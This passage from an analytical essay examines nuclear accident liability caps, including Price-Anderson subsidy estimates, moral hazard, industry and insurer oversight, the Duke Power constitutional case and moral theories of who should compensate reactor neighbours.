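A cap can still do harm. A cap of ¥1 trillion would have let TEPCO keep several trillion yen that it must now contribute, and somebody else would have had to pay that too. TEPCO's ability to pay also depended on future profits as well as what it owned in 2011, because the government kept the company in business so that it could contribute over decades. That is practical for an electricity company with millions of captive customers but might not be for other kinds of business.

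### What a severe American accident might cost

American reactor owners estimate the cost of severe accidents when they apply to renew a licence. Arceneaux and colleagues collected the estimates for the costliest modelled accident at each of eight reactors. The table compares the economic damage outside each plant, in 2019 dollars, with today's liability limit of $16.3 billion.

| Reactor | Setting | Modelled damage | Above the limit | Estimated frequency |
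|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 2, Michigan | urban | $56.8 billion | $40.5 billion | once in 140,000 years |
| Indian Point 2, New York | urban | $42.2 billion | $25.9 billion | once in 1.5 million years |
| Indian Point 3, New York | urban | $36.8 billion | $20.5 billion | once in 1.1 million years |
| Waterford 3, Louisiana | urban | $29.7 billion | $13.4 billion | once in 530,000 years |
| Sequoyah 1, Tennessee | rural | $12.0 billion | nothing | once in 155,000 years |
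| Sequoyah 2, Tennessee | rural | $12.0 billion | nothing | once in 135,000 years |
| Nine Mile Point 2, New York | rural | $10.9 billion | nothing | once in 147,000 years |
| Nine Mile Point 1, New York | rural | $6.1 billion | nothing | once in 324,000 years |

The damage would be roughly a quarter higher in today's prices, but it would exceed the limit at the same four reactors. Both reactors at Indian Point have since closed. The fund would cover about 29% of the losses from the modelled accident at Fermi 2.

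Arceneaux and colleagues conclude that an American accident is unlikely to do damage on the scale of Fukushima, which they put at $200 billion. That total includes replacement power and lost reputation, so the comparison makes the American estimates look too small. TEPCO's estimate for compensation, decontamination and storage is a better match. It is about $92 billion for three melted reactors, or $31 billion each, and four of the eight American estimates are close to or above that per-reactor figure. Most of Fukushima's fallout also blew over the Pacific, which would not happen with a plant in Michigan.

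The frequencies call for some caution because they come from the owners' own models, and each describes only the costliest accident at one reactor. The world's power reactors have had two accidents with very large releases in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, a far higher rate than any of these estimates suggests. American reactors differ in design from Chernobyl's, and after Fukushima the NRC ordered better vents and extra equipment for use when a plant loses power. But 19 American reactors, including Fermi 2, share the basic design and containment of the ones that melted down at Fukushima.

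Estimated accident costs exceed the limit for all four reactors at urban sites and for none of the rural ones. An accident near a city harms more people and property, but the limit is $16.3 billion for every large reactor. A family near Fermi 2 would therefore have to share that sum with far more claimants than a family near Nine Mile Point would.

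## What the cap is worth to operators and what it does to safety

The nuclear industry has sometimes denied that a liability cap is a subsidy. In 2002 an executive of the Nuclear Energy Institute, a lobby group, told a Senate subcommittee that the price of electricity already included the cost of Price-Anderson cover. The economist Anthony Heyes replied in Regulation (2002), a policy magazine, that the price includes only the cover operators buy, and that the subsidy is the further cover they are excused from buying. He compared it to the government offering to pay for his car insurance, which would leave him better off whether or not he crashed.

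### Measuring the subsidy

Economists usually measure the subsidy as the expected loss above the cap. For each possible size of accident, they multiply the yearly chance of it by the damage beyond the limit, and then add up the results:

subsidy = Σ pᵢ × (Dᵢ − L)

Here pᵢ is the chance per reactor per year of an accident that does damage Dᵢ, and L is the limit. The sum includes only accidents that do more damage than L.

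In the earlier example of a $100 billion meltdown, about $84 billion of the damage is above the American limit. If the chance of that meltdown is 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and no other accident exceeds the limit, the subsidy is $840,000 per reactor per year. A large reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so the subsidy is about a hundredth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

The subsidy is proportional to the probability of an accident. For the costliest accident that the owner of Fermi 2 modelled, it is about $290,000 a year. It is $25,000 for Waterford 3 and zero for the four rural reactors. But the world's reactors have had a very large release about once in 10,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the subsidy for the $100 billion meltdown would be $8.4 million a year, or a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour.

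The worst accidents matter just as much, even though they are the least likely. Suppose there is also a 1-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. It is ten times rarer than the first accident, but it adds about $980,000 a year to the subsidy, more than doubling it. A $10 trillion accident that was ten times rarer again would add another $1 million. If the damage grows as fast as the probability falls, the total depends on the largest accident the analyst includes, and nobody has data on accidents of that size.

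### What economists have estimated

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, tried to make up for the lack of data with insurance prices. The premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover gave a rough idea of how often they expected accidents. Dubin and Rothwell fitted a curve to this and the NRC's estimate of the chance of a worst-case accident, then added up the damage beyond the cap. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year under the original $560 million limit, and at $21 million after Congress raised the limit to about $7 billion in 1988.

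Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment under the same title, showed that these figures were four to ten times too high. The insurance paid the first $160 million of any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that it paid only for accidents that did less than $160 million of damage. The corrected subsidy was $13.3 million under the old limit and $2.3 million under the new one.

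Even the corrected figures depend heavily on the curve. They are based on an assumed rate of about one accident doing at least $10 billion of damage per 1.25 million reactor-years. If each of those accidents did exactly $10 billion of damage, the average would be only $8,000 per reactor-year, so nearly all of the $2.3 million comes from parts of the curve for which there were no observations.

A Canadian study shows the same problem more clearly. In *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), Heyes and Liston-Heyes estimated the subsidy for an Ontario reactor whose operator's liability was capped at C$75 million. They tried two probabilities for the worst accident and five levels of damage, and their estimates ranged from C$0.67 million to C$208 million a year. Raising the damage from $10 billion to $100 billion multiplied the subsidy by eleven. Making the $100 billion accident ten times as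 likely raised it by only 27%. Under the simple formula, the two changes would have had about the same effect.

Heyes later called his own estimate and Dubin and Rothwell's "at best, unreliable and, at worst, deeply flawed". Their method, he wrote in Regulation, assumes that somebody inside the insurance company knows the true odds of a catastrophe and sets the premium accordingly, and no such person exists. His own guess was anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. That range looks too high. Thirty cents is about $2.4 billion a year for one reactor, which would require each reactor to have a $100 billion accident about every 40 years. Even half a cent implies such an accident every 2,500 reactor-years, or four times as often as the world has had very large releases. (The article also says that the work with Liston-Heyes implies 2 to 3 cents. But $2.3 million a year is about 0.03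 cents.)

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of a 2008 study, used engineering studies instead of the curve. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and estimated injuries and property damage from a model of a release near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million. It estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor-year, or roughly 0.1% of the cost of building and running a new plant. The figure is hard to reproduce, because the one accident the chapter describes does $500 billion of damage three times in 100 million years, which comes to only $15,000 a year, and the chapter does not explain the rest. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, Congress's auditors calculated a similar amount in 1975, $317,000 to $403,000 a year per reactor in 2001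 dollars.

*An Economic Analysis of the Nuclear Liability Subsidy* (Faure and Fiore, 2009) reports Fiore's estimates for France, which she made with a refined version of the curve method. She assumed that a reactor core melts once in 10,000, 100,000 or a million years, that 19% of meltdowns become major accidents, and that a major accident costs between €10 billion and €100 billion.

| Estimate | Limit on liability | Subsidy per reactor-year |
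|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, United States | $560 million | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, United States | about $7 billion | $21 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, United States | $560 million | $13.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, United States | about $7 billion | $2.3 million |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, Canada | C$75 million | C$0.67 million to C$208 million |
| Congressional Budget Office, United States | about $10 billion | $0.6 million |
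| Faure and Fiore, France | €91 million | €0.14 million to €3.3 million |
| Faure and Fiore, France | €700 million | €0.02 million to €2.8 million |

Differences in the limits explain only part of the spread. In France, raising the limit from €91 million to €700 million cut the lowest estimate by more than 85%, but the highest by only 15%, because in the pessimistic case most of the expected loss comes from accidents that cost tens of billions, far above either limit. Estimates for the same country under the same limit differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about accidents that have never happened there.

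A German study used a different method and produced a far higher number. *Calculating a risk-appropriate insurance premium to cover third-party liability risks* (Günther, Karau and colleagues, 2011) put the average cost of a nuclear disaster at €6.09 trillion and the premium at €19.5 billion a year for each plant. The German Renewable Energy Federation, whose members compete with nuclear power, commissioned the work. A plant that saved €19.5 billion a year at 2% interest would have about €6.09 trillion after a century, so the premium is what each plant would need to set aside to pay for one disaster every hundred years. If the chance of that disaster were 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected loss would be about €61 million a year, or about three-quarters of a cent per kilowatt-hour. That is still large, but it is less than a third of 1% of the study's premium.

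The evidence suggests that today's limit gives a typical American reactor a subsidy of between a few hundred thousand and several million dollars a year. The subsidy could be much larger if trillion-dollar accidents are possible and not extremely rare.

A subsidy of that size probably does little to make companies build too many reactors. Heyes and Liston-Heyes point out that other power stations also do harm they don't pay for. They cite a study of Ontario that put the harm from coal plants with pollution scrubbers at 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour and from efficient gas plants at 1.4 cents, while most of their own estimates of the subsidy from the nuclear cap were below 1 cent. If every kind of plant had to pay for the harm it does, nuclear power might well gain customers.

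### Who gets the benefit

The formula measures how much expected loss falls on other people. The operator gains less than that from the cap, because even without one it could lose no more than it has. Suppose a reactor owner is worth $30 billion. Without the Act, a $100 billion accident would bankrupt it. If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the cap is worth at most about $300,000 a year to the owner, rather than $840,000. Victims would have borne much of the difference even without the Act.

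Geoffrey Rothwell drew a stronger conclusion in a later paper, *Does the US Subsidize Nuclear Power Insurance?* (2002). Atomic Insights, a pro-nuclear blog, quotes him as writing that the Act had involved "no direct subsidy" to the industry. The blog adds that victims are better off with the Act, since an ordinary company's liability ends at the value of the firm. This is true if the owner is small. Victims of an accident at a company worth $5 billion could collect $16.3 billion under the Act, compared with about $5.5 billion without it, from the company's assets and its $500 million insurance policy. But victims of the $30 billion company could collect almost twice as much without the Act, and they could also sue the reactor's suppliers.

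### A small average and an enormous loss

The industry has fought hard to keep the subsidy, which seems odd if it is so small. Vice President Dick Cheney said that without the Act "nobody's going to invest in nuclear power plants". Yet the Congressional Budget Office calculated that even an extra $6 million a year in premiums would raise the cost of a new plant's electricity by only 1%.

Both can be true because an expected loss of $840,000 a year is an average over a very long time. If each of the 95 reactors in the American scheme paid that much, an insurer would collect about $80 million a year. It would need more than a thousand years to collect $84 billion, and the accident might happen in the first year.

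The insurer would therefore need $84 billion available from the start, and investors would want a return for putting that much at risk. At 5% a year, the cover would cost $4.2 billion a year, or about $44 million per reactor. That is more than fifty times the expected loss, and about half a cent per kilowatt-hour. A large reinsurer could do it for less, because the same money could also back hurricane and earthquake policies. Still, the allowances in the published estimates look much too low for a loss of this size. Heyes and Liston-Heyes set aside 30% of the premium for the insurer's overheads and profit, and Fiore set aside 5% or 10% for aversion to risk.

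Victims dislike risk too. A family that could lose its house would pay more than its expected loss to avoid the risk, so the expected loss also understates what the cap costs the neighbours.

The federal government can carry this risk more cheaply than an insurer because it can borrow after an accident instead of holding the money beforehand. Congress has never charged operators for the cap, but the government could promise to pay for losses above it and charge operators $840,000 a year per reactor. If accidents are as rare as the industry believes, operators could easily afford this.

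### Why a cap might weaken care

Economists worry about the cap's effect on safety as well as its cost. People tend to take less care when somebody else will pay for the damage, a problem called moral hazard. Heyes and Liston-Heyes identify two ways it could affect a reactor. The operator has less reason to prevent an accident, and once the damage has passed the cap, it has less reason to stop the accident from getting worse, because further damage costs it nothing.

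Consider an upgrade that would halve the chance of the $100 billion meltdown, from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in 200,000. Suppose the meltdown would also cost the owner $10 billion for the ruined plant and its clean-up. The upgrade is then worth $550,000 a year to society. It reduces the owner's expected loss on its own plant by $50,000 a year, and its expected retrospective premium by only $830. An owner that considered only money would spend at most about $51,000 a year on it.

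Abolishing the cap would help, but only partly. If the company is worth $30 billion, an upgrade that halves its chance of bankruptcy is worth $150,000 a year to it. That is three times as much as with the cap, but little more than a quarter of what the upgrade is worth to society. Japan had no cap, and TEPCO still did not build defences high enough for the tsunami that struck Fukushima.

The owner's own losses encourage some precautions more than others. Heyes concedes in Regulation that an accident would cost the operator an enormous amount even with the Act, though far less than $100 billion. The owner loses the plant as soon as the core melts, whether or not any radiation gets out. At Three Mile Island the clean-up cost many times as much as the neighbours' claims. An owner therefore has strong reasons to prevent a meltdown, but much weaker reasons to pay for equipment that keeps radiation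 inside the building once a meltdown has begun. Liability to neighbours would give the owner a stronger reason to buy that equipment, but a cap removes most of that liability for the worst accidents.

### Licensing

An owner cannot skip the upgrade if the NRC requires it. The engineering paper *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (Wortman, Kee and Kannan, 2020) describes reducing moral hazard as the general purpose of this kind of regulation.

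How well this works depends on how much the rules leave to the operator. In the 1990s the City of Toronto and others challenged Canada's cap in court, and the economist Ralph Winter testified about an internal memo from Ontario Hydro, the utility that ran the province's reactors. He said the memo showed that the company had discretion over safety even under regulation, and that it looked for alternatives to spending more. Winter was sure that the cap made accidents more likely, but said that nobody could estimate precisely by how much. In 1997 Ontario Hydro stopped production at seven reactors after a report criticised its management and training and called safety only "minimally acceptable". The case shows that a regulated operator can let standards slip, but it is weak evidence about the cap, because the province owned the company and its managers had other reasons to neglect the plants.

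Regulators can also miss things. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection by several weeks.

Some free-market critics would rely on insurers to regulate safety instead. AIER (2026), an American think tank, calls on Congress to repeal the Price-Anderson Act "in order to privatize safety and insurance regulation". Repeal would expose owners to larger claims. But insurers currently sell at most $500 million of liability cover for a site, so they would lose no more in a $100 billion accident than in a $500 million one, and would have little financial reason to insist on precautions that matter only in the worst accidents.

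### Owners who watch each other

The shared pool gives every reactor owner a stake in how well the others run their plants. If each of the other 94 reactors has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a severe accident each year, an owner can expect to pay premiums of about $156,000 a year per reactor for accidents elsewhere, compared with less than $1,700 for an accident at its own reactor.

The pool gives an owner little incentive to be careful about its own plant, because the premium is the same for the best-run and worst-run reactors. But the owners as a group would pay about $15.8 billion for a severe accident, so they have good reason to find the weakest operator and make it improve. The pool gives them no added incentive to prevent damage above the limit, since a $200 billion accident would cost the pool no more than a $20 billion one.

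Congress could strengthen the incentive by raising the premiums, but not by much. Arceneaux and colleagues examined owners' accounts and concluded that owners could afford $20 million to $50 million a year for each reactor. Above that, small companies and those with many reactors might be unable to pay. The present maximum is already $24.7 million.

Owners have a bigger reason to watch each other, because one company's accident can shut down another's reactors. After Fukushima, Japan shut down reactors belonging to companies with no part in the accident. An American utility could likewise lose years of revenue because of a competitor's mistake, and no liability cap would limit that loss.

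In 1979, months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives of the other utilities but not with the public. It cannot close a plant, so it relies mostly on embarrassment and on the influence of the other owners.

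INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and senior executives soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

Plants became more reliable in INPO's first two decades. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from several a year at each reactor in the early 1980s to fewer than one by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and owners earned more when their plants ran without interruption. INPO's reviewers also missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse. Fewer shutdowns do not prove that a catastrophe has become less likely, and catastrophes are too rare to measure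 that change directly.

### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can also make companies less careful, but Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can more than make up for this if they inspect their customers, charge riskier ones more, and refuse to cover those who ignore safety standards. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks this is most likely when one specialised insurer, ideally owned by its customers, covers a few large companies against catastrophes. With several insurers, a careless company can choose the most lenient one.

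American Nuclear Insurers, the US liability pool, sends engineers to nuclear plants, recommends improvements, and bases premiums partly on each plant's performance. But the average premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million a year, so even a 20% discount would save the owner only $220,000. A new plant costs roughly $600 million a year to build and run, based on the Congressional Budget Office's figures. The threat of losing cover is a much stronger incentive, since an owner must have insurance to keep its licence.

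Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) has more money at stake in each plant. It is a mutual, owned by the utilities it insures, and it covers damage to their plants and some of the cost of long shutdowns. It also inspects plants and uses INPO's grades to set premiums, so a bad grade raises the owner's premiums as well as embarrassing it. But NEIL doesn't cover fallout damage to nearby towns, so its interests match the owner's and it has the same weak reason to consider harm outside the plant.

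These insurers at least look at how a plant is run. The federal government based the fee for its old indemnity only on a reactor's heat output, so the fee did not change if an owner halved the chance of an accident or built next to a city instead of in a desert.

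## Whether the cap is fair to the people at risk

In 1973 forty people who lived near two nuclear plants that Duke Power was building outside Charlotte, North Carolina, joined an environmental group and a labour union in a lawsuit against the liability cap. They wanted a court to declare the cap unconstitutional before the plants opened, and asked for no money because nothing had gone wrong yet. A trial judge struck down the cap in 1977, and the Supreme Court reversed the ruling a year later in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*. The two opinions contain most of the arguments about whether a cap treats a reactor's neighbours fairly, although the courts were deciding whether it was constitutional, which is a slightly different question.

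### The trial judge's objections

McMillan (1977), the trial judge in *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*, objected to the law that decided who would pay if Duke's engineers failed. He had no complaint about the engineers themselves, whose competence impressed him when he toured one of the unfinished plants.

Most of the testimony was about the odds of an accident. The government relied on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The study gave each reactor a 1-in-20,000 chance of a core melt each year, and a 1-in-a-billion chance of an accident that would do $14 billion of property damage. The Environmental Protection Agency thought the study understated the risk by a factor of one to several hundred. Henry Kendall, a physicist who testified for the neighbours, said the chance that one of Duke's four reactors would melt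 during its working life might be as high as 4%. McMillan declined to choose between these estimates. He found it enough that damage above the cap was a real possibility, and "not the kind of risk which responsible government or business places upon bystanders".

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. McMillan held that the cap violated this because the amount bore no rational relation to the losses an accident might cause, the cap gave companies less reason to be careful, and the neighbours got nothing of value in return for the claims they lost.

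Duke and the government had argued that the neighbours got something in return for the cap. They compared the Act with workers' compensation, under which injured workers give up the right to sue for full damages but collect a smaller sum without having to prove fault. McMillan was unconvinced, because North Carolina's courts had already adopted the rule in *Rylands v Fletcher* and applied strict liability to blasting and quarrying. He expected them to do the same for a reactor, so the companies gave up very little by waiving their defences. Injured workers also know roughly what they will receive, whereas the nuclear cap limits the total paid to all victims, so each victim's share shrinks as the number of victims grows. The cap applies even if the operator was grossly negligent or caused the accident on purpose.

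The defendants also cited the Warsaw Convention, a treaty that limited what airlines owed for passengers killed on international flights. McMillan replied that a passenger can stay at home, but the neighbour of a nuclear plant "has no option at all". (The United States had renounced the treaty in 1965, and returned only after the limit for American passengers rose to $75,000.) He was also sceptical of the suggestion that Congress would help after a disaster, writing that "Mr. Micawber would like that idea", a reference to the Dickens character who is always sure that something will turn up.

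McMillan also found that the Act denied the neighbours the equal protection of the law. Congress had decided that nuclear power would benefit the whole country, but put the cost on "an arbitrarily chosen segment of society", the people an accident happened to injure. He thought Congress could easily have made all the nuclear companies pay into a pool, so that their shareholders and customers bore the loss, or paid victims from the federal treasury.

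Environmental Law Reporter's *Accidents and Bookies* (1977) argued that this last point was the right one, but that McMillan had obscured it and had confused due process with the separate rule about paying for property that the government takes. It said he should simply have held that the Act made a few people bear the cost of something that benefited the nation.

### The Supreme Court's answers

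The U.S. Supreme Court reversed McMillan without a dissent, although three of the nine justices thought the federal courts should not have heard the case. Environmental Law Reporter's *Judges as Statesmen* (1978) called the majority's path around the Court's earlier decisions on who may sue "lengthy and circuitous". It added that a ruling the other way might have been enough to bring down an already struggling industry.

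The majority treated the cap as an ordinary economic regulation, which stands unless its opponents prove that Congress acted arbitrarily or irrationally. That standard settled most of the case. *Price-Anderson Act under Attack* (Earley, 1978), a law-review note written while the appeal was pending, had already pointed out that McMillan was wrong to compare the cap with the possible damage. The legal question was whether the cap served Congress's purpose of encouraging private nuclear power, which it could do however small it was by comparison.

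The Court conceded that any cap would be arbitrary in a sense, but it accepted Congress's reasoning that damage above $560 million was very unlikely and would probably lead to further relief. On safety, it replied that the cap did not weaken the licensing process and that the utility would probably suffer the largest loss in an accident. But the prospect of that loss gives the utility little reason to protect people nearby once a meltdown has begun.

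The Court doubted that the Constitution required Congress to give the neighbours anything in return for the claims it cancelled. Legislatures had often abolished old rights to sue, as when some states stopped passengers from suing a driver who gave them a free ride. But the Court found that the neighbours did get a fair substitute.

Part of this substitute was payment without proof of fault. No court had yet decided a case about a reactor accident, so nobody could be sure that strict liability would apply. Earley mentions a 1957 case in which a federal appeals court refused to apply it to damage from a nuclear weapons test. Strict liability also has exceptions for acts of God and the acts of third parties, so the neighbours might have had no claim after an earthquake or sabotage, both dangers they had emphasised. McMillan probably undervalued the waiver, though it covers only the most serious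 accidents.

The Act also assured victims of a fund to pay their claims. An expert had testified that Duke, one of the largest utilities in the country, could pay about $200 million in claims before it became insolvent. With $140 million of insurance, victims could have collected about $340 million without the Act and $560 million with it. The Court added that the Act would divide the money fairly instead of favoring whoever won in court first.

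This argument was strong in 1978, but it depends on the operator being poor. It fails today for an owner worth $30 billion, whose victims could collect almost twice as much without the cap.

The Court also gave weight to Congress's promise to take whatever action it thought necessary. It noted that Congress had helped disaster victims before without having promised to. After the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, Congress authorised full compensation for deaths, injuries and property damage. But the federal government had built that dam, and had been involved in making and shipping the fertiliser that exploded at Texas City. Neither case is much evidence of how generous Congress would be after an accident at a private company's plant.

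The Supreme Court rejected McMillan's equal-protection argument. It held that encouraging private nuclear power was reason enough to treat victims of nuclear accidents differently from other injured people, and that speculation about better ways to share the loss was "not pertinent".

The Fifth Amendment also requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the neighbours argued that a nuclear accident would take theirs. The majority did not decide whether it would. An older law, the Tucker Act, lets people sue the federal government for such compensation, and Congress had not withdrawn that right. The neighbours conceded that this was enough to defeat this part of their challenge.

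If a court ruled that a meltdown was a taking of property, the treasury would owe owners their losses above the cap, whether or not Congress wanted to pay. But owners can't rely on such a ruling. Environmental Law Reporter called the idea "tenuous", since the accident would happen at a private company's plant. The Takings Clause also protects only property, so it would not compensate people for illness.

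### Constitutional but unfair?

The Supreme Court decided only that Congress had not been irrational in capping liability. A law can be a rational way to get power stations built and still make the wrong people pay for them, and some of the Court's reasons are much weaker as arguments that the cap is fair.

The low probability of an accident is a good reason to allow a nuclear plant to operate, but it does little to explain why the few households that lose everything should go unpaid. About 1.5 million people lived within 50 miles of each Duke plant. If a reactor has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a $100 billion accident, expected losses above today's cap come to about 56 cents a year for the average person in an area like that. A defender of the cap could say that this gives nobody much to complain about, but if the risk really is that small, a government promise to pay for it would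 also be cheap.

The Court compared the neighbours' position under the Act with having to sue a utility that might go bankrupt. The neighbours wanted to compare it with having no reactor nearby, since McMillan had found that the plants would probably not exist without the Act. The Court replied in a footnote that they had never had a right to be free of nuclear power. Fletcher could agree, because his theory also permits useful activities that put other people at risk. But his theory gives the neighbours a right to payment for the harm, and a bigger share of an inadequate sum does not satisfy that right.

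So the case for the neighbours depends heavily on whether Fletcher is right that a nonreciprocal risk gives them a claim to compensation.

### Hurd's ocelot

Hurd argues against Fletcher that whether two risks count as reciprocal depends on how a court classifies them, and she sees no principled way to choose the classification. She imagines one neighbour who keeps an ocelot, a wild cat that tends to pounce from high places, and another who hangs heavy safes over the pavement. The risks are reciprocal if a court classes both as "risks from above", but not if it classes one as animal bites and the other as falling objects.

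She also argues that risks do not exist independently of what people know. A bullet that misses was always going to miss, so a probability only describes somebody's ignorance, and Fletcher does not explain whose ignorance counts. Even if he did, a court would have to add up all the risks two people pose to each other. It might find that the owner of a pit bull and a neighbour whose only pets are goldfish pose equal risks, once it had counted the neighbour's pond, tractor and boomerang.

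These problems are serious for a general theory of accidents, but they matter less for a reactor. Whether a court classes the plant's risk as radiation, damage to land or harm in general, a nearby household imposes no comparable risk on the plant. The parties can use the best public estimate of the danger, as courts do in negligence cases when they ask how much care was worth taking. The household also creates few risks that would need to be added up.

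Another of Hurd's objections also applies to reactors. If imposing the risk is what wrongs people, a company should pay everyone it endangers, whether or not an accident happens. She says that on Fletcher's logic people should be "taxed for risks, not sued for harms". But someone who walks under the safe, never notices it and is never hit seems to have lost nothing.

The best reply is probably to drop the theory's claim that exposure to a risk is a wrong in itself. Nonreciprocity can still help determine who should bear the loss from an accident that nobody caused carelessly. Somebody has to bear it, and the company that created a one-sided danger has a weaker case for escaping it than the family that lived nearby. The neighbours need only this narrower claim, because a cap takes nothing from them until they have suffered harm.

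Hurd also thinks that Fletcher's theory would in practice require a fund into which people pay according to the risks they impose. Such a fund would be absurd for dogs, barbecue grills and unlit staircases but quite manageable for 95 reactors. A government would be doing something very similar if it promised to pay the victims of a reactor accident and charged each operator a risk-based fee for that promise.

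### Who could have avoided the risk, and who gains from it

Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, also rejects Fletcher's principle. He finds no compelling moral reason to care about nonreciprocity, and argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and how the activity's benefits are distributed.

These considerations lead to much the same result as Fletcher's for the Duke plants. Duke chose the sites and the design. The neighbours could avoid the risk only by leaving home, as at least one had done, and McMillan called this a Hobson's choice. Duke's shareholders stood to profit and its million or so customers to get electricity, while the worst losses would fall on whoever was downwind.

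The theories give different answers when somebody knowingly buys a house next to a working reactor. The buyer could easily have avoided the risk, and may have paid less for the house because of it. This seems to weaken the buyer's claim on Slavny's approach. It makes no difference on Fletcher's, because the buyer still poses no danger to the plant. Fletcher's defenders can reply that if the house was cheap because the law leaves its owner unprotected, the previous owner bore that loss by selling for less. And if being able to leave defeated a claim, a company could reduce its liability just by warning people.

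Slavny's approach looks better when a town builds its own reactor, votes for it and enjoys the cheap power. Fletcher treats such benefits as irrelevant, which seems wrong here. But a household whose home becomes unusable would still have a good claim to compensation from the other residents, who received the same benefit and kept their homes.

Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, argues that liability should rest mainly on benefit, so those who gain from a risky enterprise should share the cost of the accidents it inevitably produces, even when everyone has been careful. A manufacturer that pays for injuries from its products, for example, passes some of the cost to its shareholders and some to its customers. Keating says academics have neglected this idea in favour of economics, although a study of product-liability judgments found that judges appeal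 to fairness more often than to efficiency.

Fletcher objected to arguments for spreading losses in this way. He thought they belonged to distributive justice, which concerns how a society shares its burdens, whereas tort law should depend on what the defendant did to the victim. Keating accepts that test and thinks his principle passes it, because an enterprise pays for choosing to profit from a risk that was bound to hurt somebody eventually, not for being rich.

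This reply works well for the company that runs the plant, but less well for its customers, whose only part in the risk to the neighbours was buying electricity. Keating's principle does, however, fill a gap in Fletcher's theory, which gives victims a right against the operator but offers much less guidance on what should happen when the operator runs out of money. Keating would presumably have the other people who gained pay, which is also the idea behind McMillan's industry pool.

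It is harder to say who counts as a beneficiary. Shareholders gain directly and customers gain something, but almost everyone in a country benefits from a reliable power supply. It is probably sensible to charge the people with the largest and clearest gains first, and taxpayers only for what those people cannot pay.

### Four ways to pay for a catastrophe

The table compares four arrangements for an accident whose damage exceeds both the cap and the operator's wealth.

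| Arrangement | What victims can legally claim | Who bears the excess | Do the beneficiaries pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator owes everything | all of their losses | victims, once the operator is bankrupt | yes, until the money runs out |
| Cap, with nothing above it | a share of the capped amount | victims | only up to the cap |
| Cap, with a state guarantee | all of their losses | taxpayers | up to the cap, and beyond it if the state charges operators for the guarantee |
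| Cap, with the rest left to politics | a share of the capped amount | whoever the legislature chooses | up to the cap, and beyond it only if the legislature decides they should |

Full liability preserves victims' legal right to full compensation, with the cost falling on the company's owners and, through its prices, its customers. But a company worth $30 billion can pay for only 30% of a $100 billion accident. Whipple and Okrent (1978) called this a "de facto" limit on recovery. After Fukushima, Japanese victims recovered a much larger share of their losses only because the government kept TEPCO in business and advanced it the money to pay them.

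A cap with no further compensation above it is unfair on every theory considered here. It denies payment to people exposed to a one-sided danger they could do little to avoid, and it lets those who gained from the plant keep money they would otherwise have owed in damages. The best argument for such a cap is that private companies would not build reactors without one, but the state could protect the companies and still pay the victims, as the AEC proposed in 1956.

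The strongest reason to think the state owes victims the remainder is that it cancelled their claims. Before Congress acted, somebody hurt by a reactor could try to recover everything from its owner and suppliers. Congress removed that possibility for a public purpose, so on this argument the state owes victims at least what they could have collected from the companies. The case for paying losses beyond that amount depends on Keating's idea that those who gain should share the cost. The government licensed these plants because it thought the whole country would gain.

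A state guarantee is the only one of the four arrangements that both entitles victims to full compensation and makes it likely that they will receive it. Its weakness is that taxpayers pay for it, including some who get no power from reactors, while the shareholders keep their profits. Charging operators a fee or recovering the money from the industry afterwards would correct most of this.

In the United States, victims would depend on Congress to cover losses above the cap. If Congress paid in full and promptly, they would receive as much as under a guarantee, but they would have no right to the money. Well-organised victims, or those with a powerful senator, might get more than others with the same losses. McMillan hoped that a future Congress would be "more generous than past Congresses have been wise", but he did not think this hope could replace a right to be paid.

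### What money cannot repair

All four arrangements assume that money can make up for the harm. It mostly can for the loss of a house, less so for a farm that a family has worked for generations, and not at all for a death. The Reactor Safety Study estimated that, in the worst case, an accident would kill 3,300 people soon afterwards and about 45,000 through cancer over the following decades. Their families could receive compensation, but the people who died, who would have the strongest claims, could not.

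Fletcher's idea that the law should tax useful activities instead of prohibiting them is easiest to accept when the damage is to something like a dock, which the owner can repair. It would be disturbing if a company claimed it could expose a town to a serious chance of death because it had set aside enough money to compensate the families. Guaranteed payment can't make a badly sited or badly run reactor acceptable. Regulators have to keep the chance of a fatal accident very low, and compensation is for the accidents that still happen.

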